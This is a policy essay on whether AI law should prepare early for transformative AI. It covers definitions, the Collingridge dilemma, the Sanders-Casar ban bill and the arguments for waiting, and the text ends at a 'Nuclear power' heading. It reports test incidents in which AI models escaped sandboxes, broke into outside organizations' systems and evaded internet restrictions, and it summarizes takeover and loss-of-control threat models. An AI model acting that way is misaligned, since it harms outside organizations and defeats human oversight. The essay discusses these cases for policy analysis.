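# Should AI policy today anticipate transformative AI?

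## What transformative AI means, and why the timing of rules is hard

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, or more. Experts disagree on whether such a change will come within a few years, within decades or not at all. Meanwhile, governments are writing AI laws and have to decide how far those laws should prepare for it. A law written early may rest on a wrong guess about the technology, but if governments wait, people and firms may come to depend on the technology too heavily for anyone to change it.

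### Transformative AI, AGI and superintelligence

The term "transformative AI" dates from May 2016, when Karnofsky (2016) explained in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* which kind of AI mattered to Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky started by asking which developments in history had mattered most and left aside comparisons with the human mind. He therefore defined transformative AI by its effects, as AI that brings "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Winter and Bullock (2026) adopted the same wording in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance.

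Karnofsky thought that this left a great deal to judgment, so he added a more concrete version. Under it, AI is transformative if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

- It could do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing another technology that goes on to be the main driver of such a transition.
- It could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labor, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of world wages.
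- It is itself the main driver of the transition, as a very advanced surveillance system or autonomous weapon might be.

Karnofsky pointed out that neither definition strictly implies the other. A statistician could at least try to apply the test about jobs and wages. Nobody could confirm the shorter definition until the transition was under way, which is a drawback for a legislature that wants to act beforehand.

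Many people use the word "transformative" far more loosely. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone collected examples, including a 2018 White House statement that AI was quickly transforming American life and business. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser reports that most people who encounter Karnofsky's definition misunderstand it.

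Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone tried to clear this up with a three-level scale. All three levels involve "practically irreversible" change, meaning change that a group could not undo even if it had the will, knowledge and resources. Narrowly transformative AI would change a single domain, as nuclear weapons changed war, and they thought that wider use of existing surveillance technology might be enough. Transformative AI, without a qualifier, would change most important parts of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI would shift the basic measures of human progress and well-being. To show how rare such a shift is, they plotted world economic output and war-making capacity over roughly four thousand years, and the industrial revolution stands out as a sharp bend in both curves. Karnofsky's transformative AI belongs at this top level, so someone who compares AI to electricity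 is making a much smaller claim than his.

Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) are based on ability, but they differ in what they require. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses the term for a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores AI systems from 0 to 100 percent using the kind of test batteries psychologists give to people. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by performance on most economically valuable work.

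Superintelligence is well beyond any of these. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defined it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every domain of interest. Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar. Their superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and it would need a tenth of the time or less.

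AI could be transformative without being AGI. Karnofsky's example is a system that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments well enough to speed up technological progress as much as the industrial revolution did, but remains poor at many other things. AGI could also arrive without being transformative. Genewein and colleagues leave open the possibility that it would be a "normal technology", a phrase from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, with effects no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone.

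Legislators have begun to write their own definitions. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, get into secured systems without authorization and keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down. A system could meet all three of these criteria and still fall far short of the DeepMind bar. Current systems may already meet the criterion about AI research, since Winter and Bullock note that engineers at some leading companies credit them with most of the code for the next ones.

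The terms also refer to different moments. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and the human authors checked, distinguishes three: when a capability first exists, usually inside the company that built it; when it enters wide use; and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or national security. Definitions of AGI mostly concern whether a capability exists, while Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI concerns its effects on society. The gap between the two can be long. American manufacturing took two to four decades to turn electricity into sector-wide productivity gains. The gap may be shorter for software; ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. An AI researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could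 therefore both be right.

How transformative AI is defined affects policy. Sarma and colleagues argue that labor policy can follow the economic data, but that safety rules should follow capabilities, because a dangerous ability can matter before many people have access to it. They also cite wargames from 2024 in which participants' recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

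### "Near-term" and "long-term"

Arguments about AI policy often contrast near-term issues with long-term ones. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that writers who draw this contrast tend to define the two terms by different criteria. For example, Miles Brundage's 2017 guide to AI policy work defines near-term issues by date, as those society is grappling with today, and long-term issues by technology, as those that arise only, or mostly, once AI is much more advanced.

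Prunkl and Whittlestone separate four dimensions, each of which is a spectrum.

| Dimension | "Near-term" end | "Long-term" end |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | AI systems in use now | much more advanced systems |
| Impacts | immediate effects on society | effects far into the future |
| Certainty | fairly clear problems | uncertain or speculative ones |
| Extremity | effects of any size | mainly very large effects |

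A program used to direct police patrols can be both a near-term and a long-term issue. It is near-term in capabilities because the technology already exists. But Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether the injustices that current algorithms perpetuate could have very long-lasting and even irreversible consequences for inequality, which would make the program a long-term issue in its impacts. These effects also differ widely in certainty, since an auditor can count the program's errors this year, but its effect on inequality in forty years is guesswork.

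The opposite combination has since appeared. AI agents that can break into computer systems are well beyond any AI in use in 2020. By November 2026, Crowell & Moring expected Congress to take up cybersecurity because such agents had already enabled breaches.

Conflating these dimensions has led people to argue past each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni used survey data to argue that experts did not see superintelligence as a threat because few of them expected it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's case for concern did not assume that superintelligence was coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was over how important and tractable it is to work on the problem today.

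They trace such differences partly to facts, such as how fast AI is progressing and whether anyone can usefully prepare for it. The differences also stem partly from values, such as whether we owe more to people now alive than to later generations, or whether we owe more to the worst off. Better forecasts would help resolve the factual disagreements but not the disagreements about values. They also concede that the four dimensions are not independent. Anyone who wants to work on the largest possible effects usually has to accept speculation, and they suspect that this tension between stakes and certainty is a major reason the two camps remain divided.

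### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

The difficulty of timing rules is older than the debate about AI. David Collingridge of the University of Aston gave the classic account of it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that to avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know that it has or will have them and be able to change the technology. Often at least one of these conditions fails. Early on there is an information problem, because nobody can easily predict a technology's effects before it is well developed and widely used. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", Collingridge wrote, in a passage that Evgeny Morozov quotes in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012). Later, when the need is plain, there is a power problem, because the technology has become entrenched and is hard, slow and expensive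 to control or change.

The information problem is unusually bad with AI. Winter and Bullock point out that a system may have capabilities that its own makers do not know about at first. Genewein and colleagues add that AI can speed up research, but that in many fields each further advance takes more and more effort. Which effect is stronger in the long run depends on the difference between two growth rates, and that difference is hard to measure early on, when a forecast would be most useful.

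Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone illustrate the power problem with one trivial and one serious example of what they call lock-in. The QWERTY keyboard, patented in 1878, is still standard, though many people now think the layout is suboptimal. Health care and trade depend so heavily on electricity that trying to remove it would very likely cause deaths on a catastrophic scale.

Collingridge recommended what he called intelligent trial and error, which means keeping decisions decentralized, building technologies so that they stay flexible, and learning quickly while mistakes do little damage. He did not conclude from his dilemma that governments should regulate early. Others have drawn a precautionary lesson from it, and scholars still argue over what to do with it. Genus and Stirling, for instance, reread his work in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* for what it can add to current debates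 about responsible innovation. The dilemma identifies drawbacks to acting early and to acting late, but it doesn't determine when to act. That depends on how bad a mistake would be and whether anyone could repair it.

A related difficulty is the pacing problem, in which technology changes faster than the laws that govern it. Larry Downes wrote in 2009 that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. The pacing problem is worth distinguishing from the Collingridge dilemma, which Adam Thierer, a libertarian policy writer, regards as little more than a restatement of it. A technology that develops slowly can still become entrenched before its harms are apparent, and a legislature can fall behind a fast-changing technology even when everyone understands its harms.

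AI offers many examples of the pacing problem. Sarma and colleagues recall that the International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025 and meant to be annual, needed two updates that autumn because capabilities had advanced. In late 2025, four companies released major new models within 25 days. In December 2026, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, objected on the same grounds to a proposal for three years of federal preemption, in which federal law would displace state law on the same matter. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he told a panel, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

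Lead time, the time from a decision to act until a rule or institution works in practice, makes the problem worse. Winter and Bullock estimate that it takes years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and design legal powers that are flexible enough. They also expect that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building more capable AI systems, could make progress even faster.

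### Four positions and five questions

Governments get four kinds of advice about transformative AI. Some people want legislatures to pass binding rules before it arrives, because they fear it will be too late afterwards. Others, Thierer among them, would rely on existing law and wait for experience, because governments have a poor record of predicting technology. Critics of the focus on future systems want lawmakers to first address the harm that existing AI systems do through biased decisions, fraud, surveillance and lost jobs. Winter and Bullock want governments to build regulatory capacity now and decide on most of the rules later, a strategy they call radical optionality.

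These positions are not watertight, and a politician could vote for parts of several. They part on five questions:

- How soon might transformative AI come, compared with the time it takes to make a law work?
- Is it safer to act before harm appears, or to learn from use and act then?
- Do early rules and institutions last?
- Does attention to future risks take attention away from present harms?
- Can anyone write a workable law for systems that do not yet exist?

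Some answers support more than one position. For example, if early rules tend to last, that is a reason to adopt good ones quickly, but equally a reason to wait while nobody knows which rules are good.

As of early December 2026, rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, are in force in the European Union and California, and New York has passed a similar law that takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to a legal note that Mondaq published in April. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency statement as the main federal attempts to override state AI laws over the past year. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will take control in January, with a Republican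 president still in office. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think the states may move faster. They also relay a report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, a leading House bill, to displace only weaker state laws and to require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement.

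## The case for making binding rules before transformative AI arrives

Supporters of early binding rules want legislatures to act before transformative AI arrives because they expect some of its effects to be permanent. They don't have to believe that it is certain to come soon or to do harm. A serious chance of both is enough for their argument, which runs as follows:

1. Transformative AI may arrive within the planning period of a law, meaning the years a legislature needs to pass it and make it work plus the years it stays in force.
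2. Nobody could undo some of the harms that such AI might do.
3. The companies that develop it would not bear the full cost of those harms.
4. Some chances to prevent the harms will disappear before the harms themselves appear.
5. Governments should therefore adopt binding rules before anyone has seen the harms.

The four premises are empirical, but nobody can test them directly because they concern systems that do not exist yet. The evidence for them consists of forecasts, comparisons with other technologies, and incidents involving current AI. The conclusion also depends on a value judgment, that a serious chance of irreversible harm justifies imposing burdens on people now, and on a practical assumption, that legislators can write rules that would reduce the harm. A person could accept all four premises and still want to wait because they think rules written today would regulate the wrong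 things.

### Irreversible harm and who pays for it

Nick Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn gave an early version of the argument in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020). They asked which considerations deserve more weight than usual if superintelligence is possible, whatever a person's initial politics, but did not propose a law. One consideration is that everybody would share the risk of creating superintelligence, including people who had no say in it. Their example is a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. They concluded that, in fairness, she should also share in the benefits. The example also supports the argument for binding rules, because a company that weighs only its own losses will take more risk than she would accept.

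They also wanted the world to be able to stabilize itself by imposing strict controls if countries' failure to coordinate threatened a catastrophe. But faster progress was another of their goals, since people who could have benefited from the technology lose out when it comes late. Their analysis therefore offers little support for a permanent ban.

A group of 25 researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, made a more direct case for law in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024). They argued that governments must take seriously the possibility that AI will outperform people in many critical fields within this decade or the next. If such systems autonomously pursued goals that nobody wanted, people might permanently lose control of them. A 2023 draft of the paper compared AI developers to manufacturers that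 cut costs by releasing waste into rivers and leave society to deal with the result. The researchers also pointed out that governments took decades to acknowledge and confront climate change, and that decades could be too long for AI.

Incidents in the summer of 2026 support the premise that AI development can harm outsiders who never agreed to the risk. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, OpenAI models under test broke out of an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations during testing, and a Meta model hacked another company after a testing error gave it internet access. These incidents are much weaker evidence of irreversible harm, because a company can repair its servers after a break-in. To show that harm could be irreversible,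 supporters rely mostly on arguments about future systems, such as the loss of control that Bengio and Hinton's group describes, or about the spread of an engineered virus. Economists have modeled how irreversible harm changes the best time to act.

### What cannot be left until later

Waiting to make rules could leave governments too little time to act. It might still be the better choice, even if some harms would be permanent, particularly if AI will soon help governments understand the problem. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which considers this possibility, the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse expect AI that can do research to compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less, without a matching increase in the speed of human decision-making. At ten times the historical pace, the three years from the start of the Manhattan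 Project to the bombing of Hiroshima would shrink to less than four months.

MacAskill and Moorhouse list "grand challenges" that such a period would bring, including AI systems taking power from people, new weapons of mass destruction, a small group using AI to seize control of a country, and questions about the moral standing of digital minds and the ownership of resources in space. They accept that people can leave many of the details until later, when they will know more and have better AI advisers. Working out details today would waste effort if those advisers could settle them quickly.

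Policymakers cannot always wait for more capable AI to help them. Some challenges may come before AI is good enough to help. For example, AI might make it easier to design a pathogen before it makes it easier to defend against one. Other preparations take a long time even with good advice. And some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Two countries that each think they might lose an AI race have a reason to promise now that the winner will share power and resources, but once one of them has won, it has little reason to sign. Nor could a later law bind a small group that had already used AI to take control of a state.

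MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument is the most developed defense of the premise that some opportunities to act disappear early. The historical evidence on how often early choices persist is mixed. Many of the preparations they want, such as raising awareness among decision-makers and using AI to improve how institutions reason, require no binding rules. Their argument gives a legislature reason to act early on the concentration of power or on weapons, where delay could remove the ability to act, but much less reason to settle every technical standard in advance.

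### Safety duties and licenses

Supporters of early rules disagree about how strict they should be. The mildest rules let companies build what they like but impose enforceable safety duties. Laws of this kind are in force in the European Union and California, and several bills in Congress would go further. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* describes two of them. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would require audits that depend on a developer's revenue and resources. It would also create an under secretary of commerce to license the independent organizations that assess the companies, and let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's development work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran,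 would require developers of advanced systems to maintain ways to shut them down.

Under a licensing law, by contrast, a company may not proceed until it has shown a regulator that its system is safe enough. The United States already regulates medicines this way. A manufacturer needs the Food and Drug Administration's permission to begin human trials and its approval to sell the drug. Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors wanted governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable future systems, and to halt it if worrying abilities appeared. They also wanted strict requirements to take effect automatically when AI reached certain capability milestones, and to relax if progress slowed, so that a legislature would not have to guess when AI would reach those milestones.

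S. 2938, a Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, falls between safety duties and licensing. It would bar companies from deploying systems trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they had taken part in a federal evaluation program. According to Congress Docket's summary, the minimum fine would be $1 million per day. The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up the program, which would include classified testing and attempts to break a model's safeguards using a skilled attacker's methods. Under the text on Congress.wiki, the department would also help Congress assess whether the systems could reach superintelligence or escape human oversight. The bill would regulate release, not training, so it would do little about a model that causes damage inside the developer's laboratory, as in the Hugging Face breach, when the models were still under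 test.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The strictest version of the position is prohibition. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports that bills in the United States and the United Kingdom seek a ban. The American companion bills, Sanders's S. 5493 in the Senate and Casar's H.R. 10538 in the House, would permanently ban superintelligence. They would also temporarily pause other advanced AI, then replace the pause with a licensing system.

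The definition of superintelligence narrowed before the bills were introduced. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's September 3 summary, included systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their September 23 press release, as it appears in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". The earlier wording could have banned a system at the level of an ordinary person, which many researchers would call AGI rather than superintelligence. The newer wording sets a higher bar, but the press release doesn't specify whether the comparison is with an average person or with the best expert in each field.

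Under an alternative test in both versions, a system is superintelligent if it is capable enough to disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. A system could meet this test without being better than people at most things. The test could also be hard to apply, because a regulator would have to judge from experiments whether a model could do something that nobody would let it try.

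A separate provision would apply much sooner. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement. The press release describes the target as AI's capacity to develop new AI "instead of humans". The bill's reach would depend heavily on that phrase, since models already write much of the code for their successors, but people still direct the work.

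The pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. A regulator can check this more easily than whether a system exceeds human cognition. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computation, estimates that OpenAI already used about twice that much to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. The pause would therefore affect practically every new frontier model.

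The pause would end when a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had established safety rules and a process for reviewing models. That could take years. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for instance, opened in July 2011, a year after Congress created it, and issued its main mortgage rules in January 2013. A president who opposed the law could prolong the pause by neglecting the department.

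After that, companies would have to submit plans to the department before developing an advanced model and get its final approval before releasing it. The department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Company decision-makers who recklessly violated the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face what they call the corporate death penalty, which would require it to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

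Some people in the industry support the proposal. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". His reasoning fits the argument from irreversible harm, since it doesn't depend on a prediction that things will go badly. Others who worry about the same risks are less convinced. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but that getting this right calls for "a more measured approach".

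Neither bill has left committee, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them after the current Congress ends in January 2027. The new Democratic majorities improve the bills' chances of a hearing, and after the elections Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause, regulation and a ban. But Landes doubts that Democrats would unite behind a bill with 20-year prison terms, and President Donald Trump could veto it. In September he told the United Nations that "we will only encourage superintelligence". He may not have used the word quite as Sanders and Casar do, because in the same speech he announced that government documents would now call all artificial intelligence "super intelligence".

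### Company promises as a substitute for law

A statute would be less necessary if AI companies voluntarily stopped when their systems became dangerous. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes such promises from three companies. In 2025, Meta said it would "stop development" and OpenAI said it would "halt further development" if their technology went beyond what they could operate safely and safeguards were not in place. In 2023, Anthropic said it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if they outpaced its safeguards.

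Anthropic withdrew its promise in February 2026, when it rewrote the policy that contained it. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The withdrawal is perhaps the clearest evidence for the view that promises cannot replace law. Anthropic has presented itself as unusually cautious, and it abandoned its commitment before any rival had forced it to choose between pausing and keeping up. The new condition also makes a pause least likely when the race is closest and companies are under the most pressure to take risks. A law that bound all American developers would remove at least the domestic part of this problem, since none of them would lose ground to another by obeying it.

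Events later in the year partly weaken this case, because OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some of their work. Sanders's office therefore went too far when it claimed on September 3 that none of the three companies had taken meaningful steps to back up their words. On August 18, Axios reported, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic wrote on August 31 that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI stopped further training of its most capable models after an agent got around a restriction on internet access, the Press Trust of India reported. Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had also shelved a model planned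 for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits.

Companies do sometimes pause, even when it costs them money, and they have a real incentive to do so because breaches damage their reputations and expose them to lawsuits. But most of these pauses followed an incident, and the Hugging Face breach had already affected an outside company. The companies decided what to pause and for how long, and no regulator could order them to continue the pause. Stopping afterwards may be good enough for reversible harms, but not for the harms that worry supporters of early rules, which leave no opportunity to stop afterwards.

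Federal policy still relies mainly on cooperation. According to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release. Casar objects that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry".

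### Competition with other countries

A national law cannot bind developers abroad. If the United States stops training advanced models and China continues, the most capable systems may come from China. The risk would be no smaller, and Americans would have less influence over it. Trump puts the point more simply, saying "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Landes raises it as an objection to a pause without a parallel agreement, and Casar acknowledges that people in the industry have raised it too.

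In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Abiri (2025) disputes what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that countries must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He argues that it rests on three assumptions. The first is that a country that moves faster will gain a lasting lead. Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index, in which the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months. The second is that rules greatly slow innovation. Against this, he cites a pilot of a federal risk-management framework in which 67 percent of participants said it had streamlined their work, and a study in which financial technology firms raised 15 percent more money after entering a program of supervised testing. The third is that winning would make a country safer. Abiri thinks the race would instead lead countries to deploy systems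 they could not control, and would give their adversaries dangerous capabilities as the technology spread.

His evidence on innovation supports mild rules better than strict ones. The risk-management framework is voluntary, and a supervised testing program usually relaxes the rules for the firms that join it. Neither is much evidence of what would happen to a company that had to stop training new models until a department was ready to review them. The objection from competition is fairly weak against audits, incident reports and shutdown mechanisms, which may take a developer weeks, and strongest against a unilateral pause of unknown length.

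A domestic pause makes the most sense if the United States has a large lead over China, or if the pause helps to bring about an agreement. Trump told the United Nations that the country was ahead "by a lot". If he is right, it could slow down for a while without losing its lead. If the gap is as small as Abiri's figures from early 2025 suggest, the lead is hardly worth sacrificing safety for, but a pause could let a rival overtake the United States within months.

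Leading developers mostly want such an agreement first. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a statement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders on a separate bill to halt data center construction, notes that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms. The bill's findings, in the official text on GovInfo, also quote a 2023 statement by Sam Altman of OpenAI that the leading projects would need "some degree of coordination".

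Amodei went further on September 12 in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to ANI, he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. The other two steps depend on rivals. A statute could help even companies that want to slow down, because competitors who privately agree to limit output may violate antitrust law. WLRN reports that Trump was suspicious of the appeal, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", and that he called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax".

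The Sanders and Casar bills would order the pause at home without waiting for other countries, while directing the government to seek a worldwide ban through treaties, export controls and work with allies. Representative Ro Khanna asked for a more modest agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". On September 25, after Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping in Washington, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios. China's statement a day later referred to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". An incident channel lets each government warn the other when something goes wrong, but it does not limit what either country builds. A limit would also require a way to check compliance, which is why Steinhauser, who would not endorse the ban, has called for a deal that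 is "enforceable, verifiable".

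## The case for waiting until there is experience to legislate from

Most people who want legislatures to wait doubt that lawmakers can write rules that would reduce a harm nobody has seen. They think that good rules come from experience with actual harms, that forecasts of technology are too poor to replace that experience, and that a mistaken law is hard to repeal. People can hold this position without believing that AI is harmless.

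### Permissionless innovation

This position is best known as permissionless innovation, the idea that people may try new technologies and business models by default, without asking a government first. Thierer, a senior fellow at the free-market think tank R Street Institute, wrote a 2014 book with that title. In the institute's *Weekend Interview*, he contrasts it with the precautionary principle, which he calls the "mother, may I" approach. Under that principle, the possibility of serious harm justifies restriction before there is proof.

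Thierer would let experiments go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and would use targeted laws against specific abuses, according to R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI*. Winter and Bullock add that he would have the government help industry regulate itself through "soft law", or nonbinding standards and guidelines. In his 2024 testimony for the hearing *White House Overreach on AI*, Thierer asked Congress for a national "pro-innovation policy framework".

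The case for waiting depends heavily on what counts as a concrete, near-term threat. AI agents that break into companies' servers are now such a threat by any reasonable definition. A permanent loss of human control might qualify only when it was too late to respond, so supporters of early rules would not accept this as the test for when to legislate.

In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, the legal scholars Dickinson and Frazier (2025) argue that lawmakers are far more likely to err by acting rashly than by waiting too long. They write that new technologies cause wonder, then anxiety, then legislation. One of their examples is the elevator, which led to a large body of rules and case law even though demonstrations had gone well. It is an odd example, because elevators still spread around the world, and the rules may have helped.

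In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) expects legislators to get the details wrong. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, he argues that they cannot gather the scattered, changing knowledge that a finely tuned rule would need. Large companies also have more reason than ordinary voters to lobby over the details, so they tend to shape the rules in their own favor. For instance, after Mississippi required social media platforms to verify users' ages, Bluesky, a small rival to the major platforms, stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon, another small rival, said it lacked the means to comply. Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* raises a similar suspicion that Anthropic supports regulation out of self-interest. The objection that regulation favors large companies is weaker against rules that apply only to the largest developers, as many proposed rules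 for frontier models do.

Forecasts of new technology have a mixed record. Winter and Bullock recall that forecasters underestimated the growth of solar power for over a decade, expecting it to level off while the industry grew by about 25 percent a year. That is a reason to distrust forecasts, but not to assume there is plenty of time, since solar power spread faster than the forecasters expected. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor find that people predict AI's capabilities better than its effects on society. They cite Daniel Kokotajlo, whose 2021 essay about the years to 2026 was "eerily accurate" on the technology but mostly wrong about its social impact. Many people expected AI to manipulate elections, which has not happened on the scale they feared, while few expected chatbots to contribute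 to delusions. A legislature therefore has a better basis for rules about what AI systems can do than about how society will change.

Dickinson and Frazier think legislatures seldom correct their mistakes quickly, because companies reorganize around a new law and the people who work on compliance come to depend on it. They cite California's flammability rule for furniture, which became in effect a national standard and led manufacturers to fill furniture with flame retardants whose harm to health people understood only later. They also cite federal environmental impact statements, which may cost $250,000 to $2 million each, although the Government Accountability Office found little information on the costs and benefits of the process. They would accept laws that expire unless renewed, but doubt that politicians have the patience for them. In comments to the White House science office, the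 International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) recommends "strategic forbearance" to preserve option value, a finance term for the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. The economist Joshua Gans has modeled what societies gain by learning from use.

People who want to wait before legislating should be able to say what they are waiting for. Dean Ball, a policy writer, did so with SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. He explains in Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy* that he opposed the bill because models could not yet reflect on their work, notice mistakes and backtrack well enough to pose a near-term catastrophic risk. He publicly promised to reconsider if that changed. Within weeks of the release of OpenAI's o1, a model built to reason through problems, he decided that it had changed, and a year later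 he supported the bill's successor, SB 53. His example shows that evidence from testing can be enough to end the wait before a disaster happens, though few legislators commit themselves to a condition like his.

### The Audio Home Recording Act

Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 in response to digital audio tape, which let people make perfect copies of music at home. Record companies feared that a single purchase could lead to an endless chain of copies. The Act required consumer digital audio recorders to include a system that allowed copies of an original but blocked copies of those copies. Manufacturers had to pay a royalty of 2 percent on recorders and 3 percent on blank media, and in exchange consumers could copy music for their own use without risking a lawsuit.

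Most consumers never adopted digital audio tape. By the late 1990s, people were copying songs to personal computers, which the Act did not cover because copying music was not their primary purpose. The record companies' trade association sued the maker of the Rio, an early portable MP3 player. In *RIAA v. Diamond Multimedia* (1999), a federal appeals court held that the Act did not cover the Rio either, because it copied files from a computer's hard drive. Within seven years of its passage, the law applied to little of the music copying people did.

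The case supports Dickinson and Frazier's warning against laws built around one type of device. But the Rio's maker told the court that the exemption for computers was part of a bargain, without which the computer industry would have fought the bill. The case is therefore as much an example of lobbying as of failed prediction. The Act also did fairly little damage by becoming outdated, and courts applied ordinary copyright law to file-sharing services such as Napster. An outdated law that does nothing is no worse than no law, except that people may think someone has dealt with the problem. To show that legislatures should wait, opponents of early rules need examples in which the rules themselves did serious harm.

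### Nuclear power

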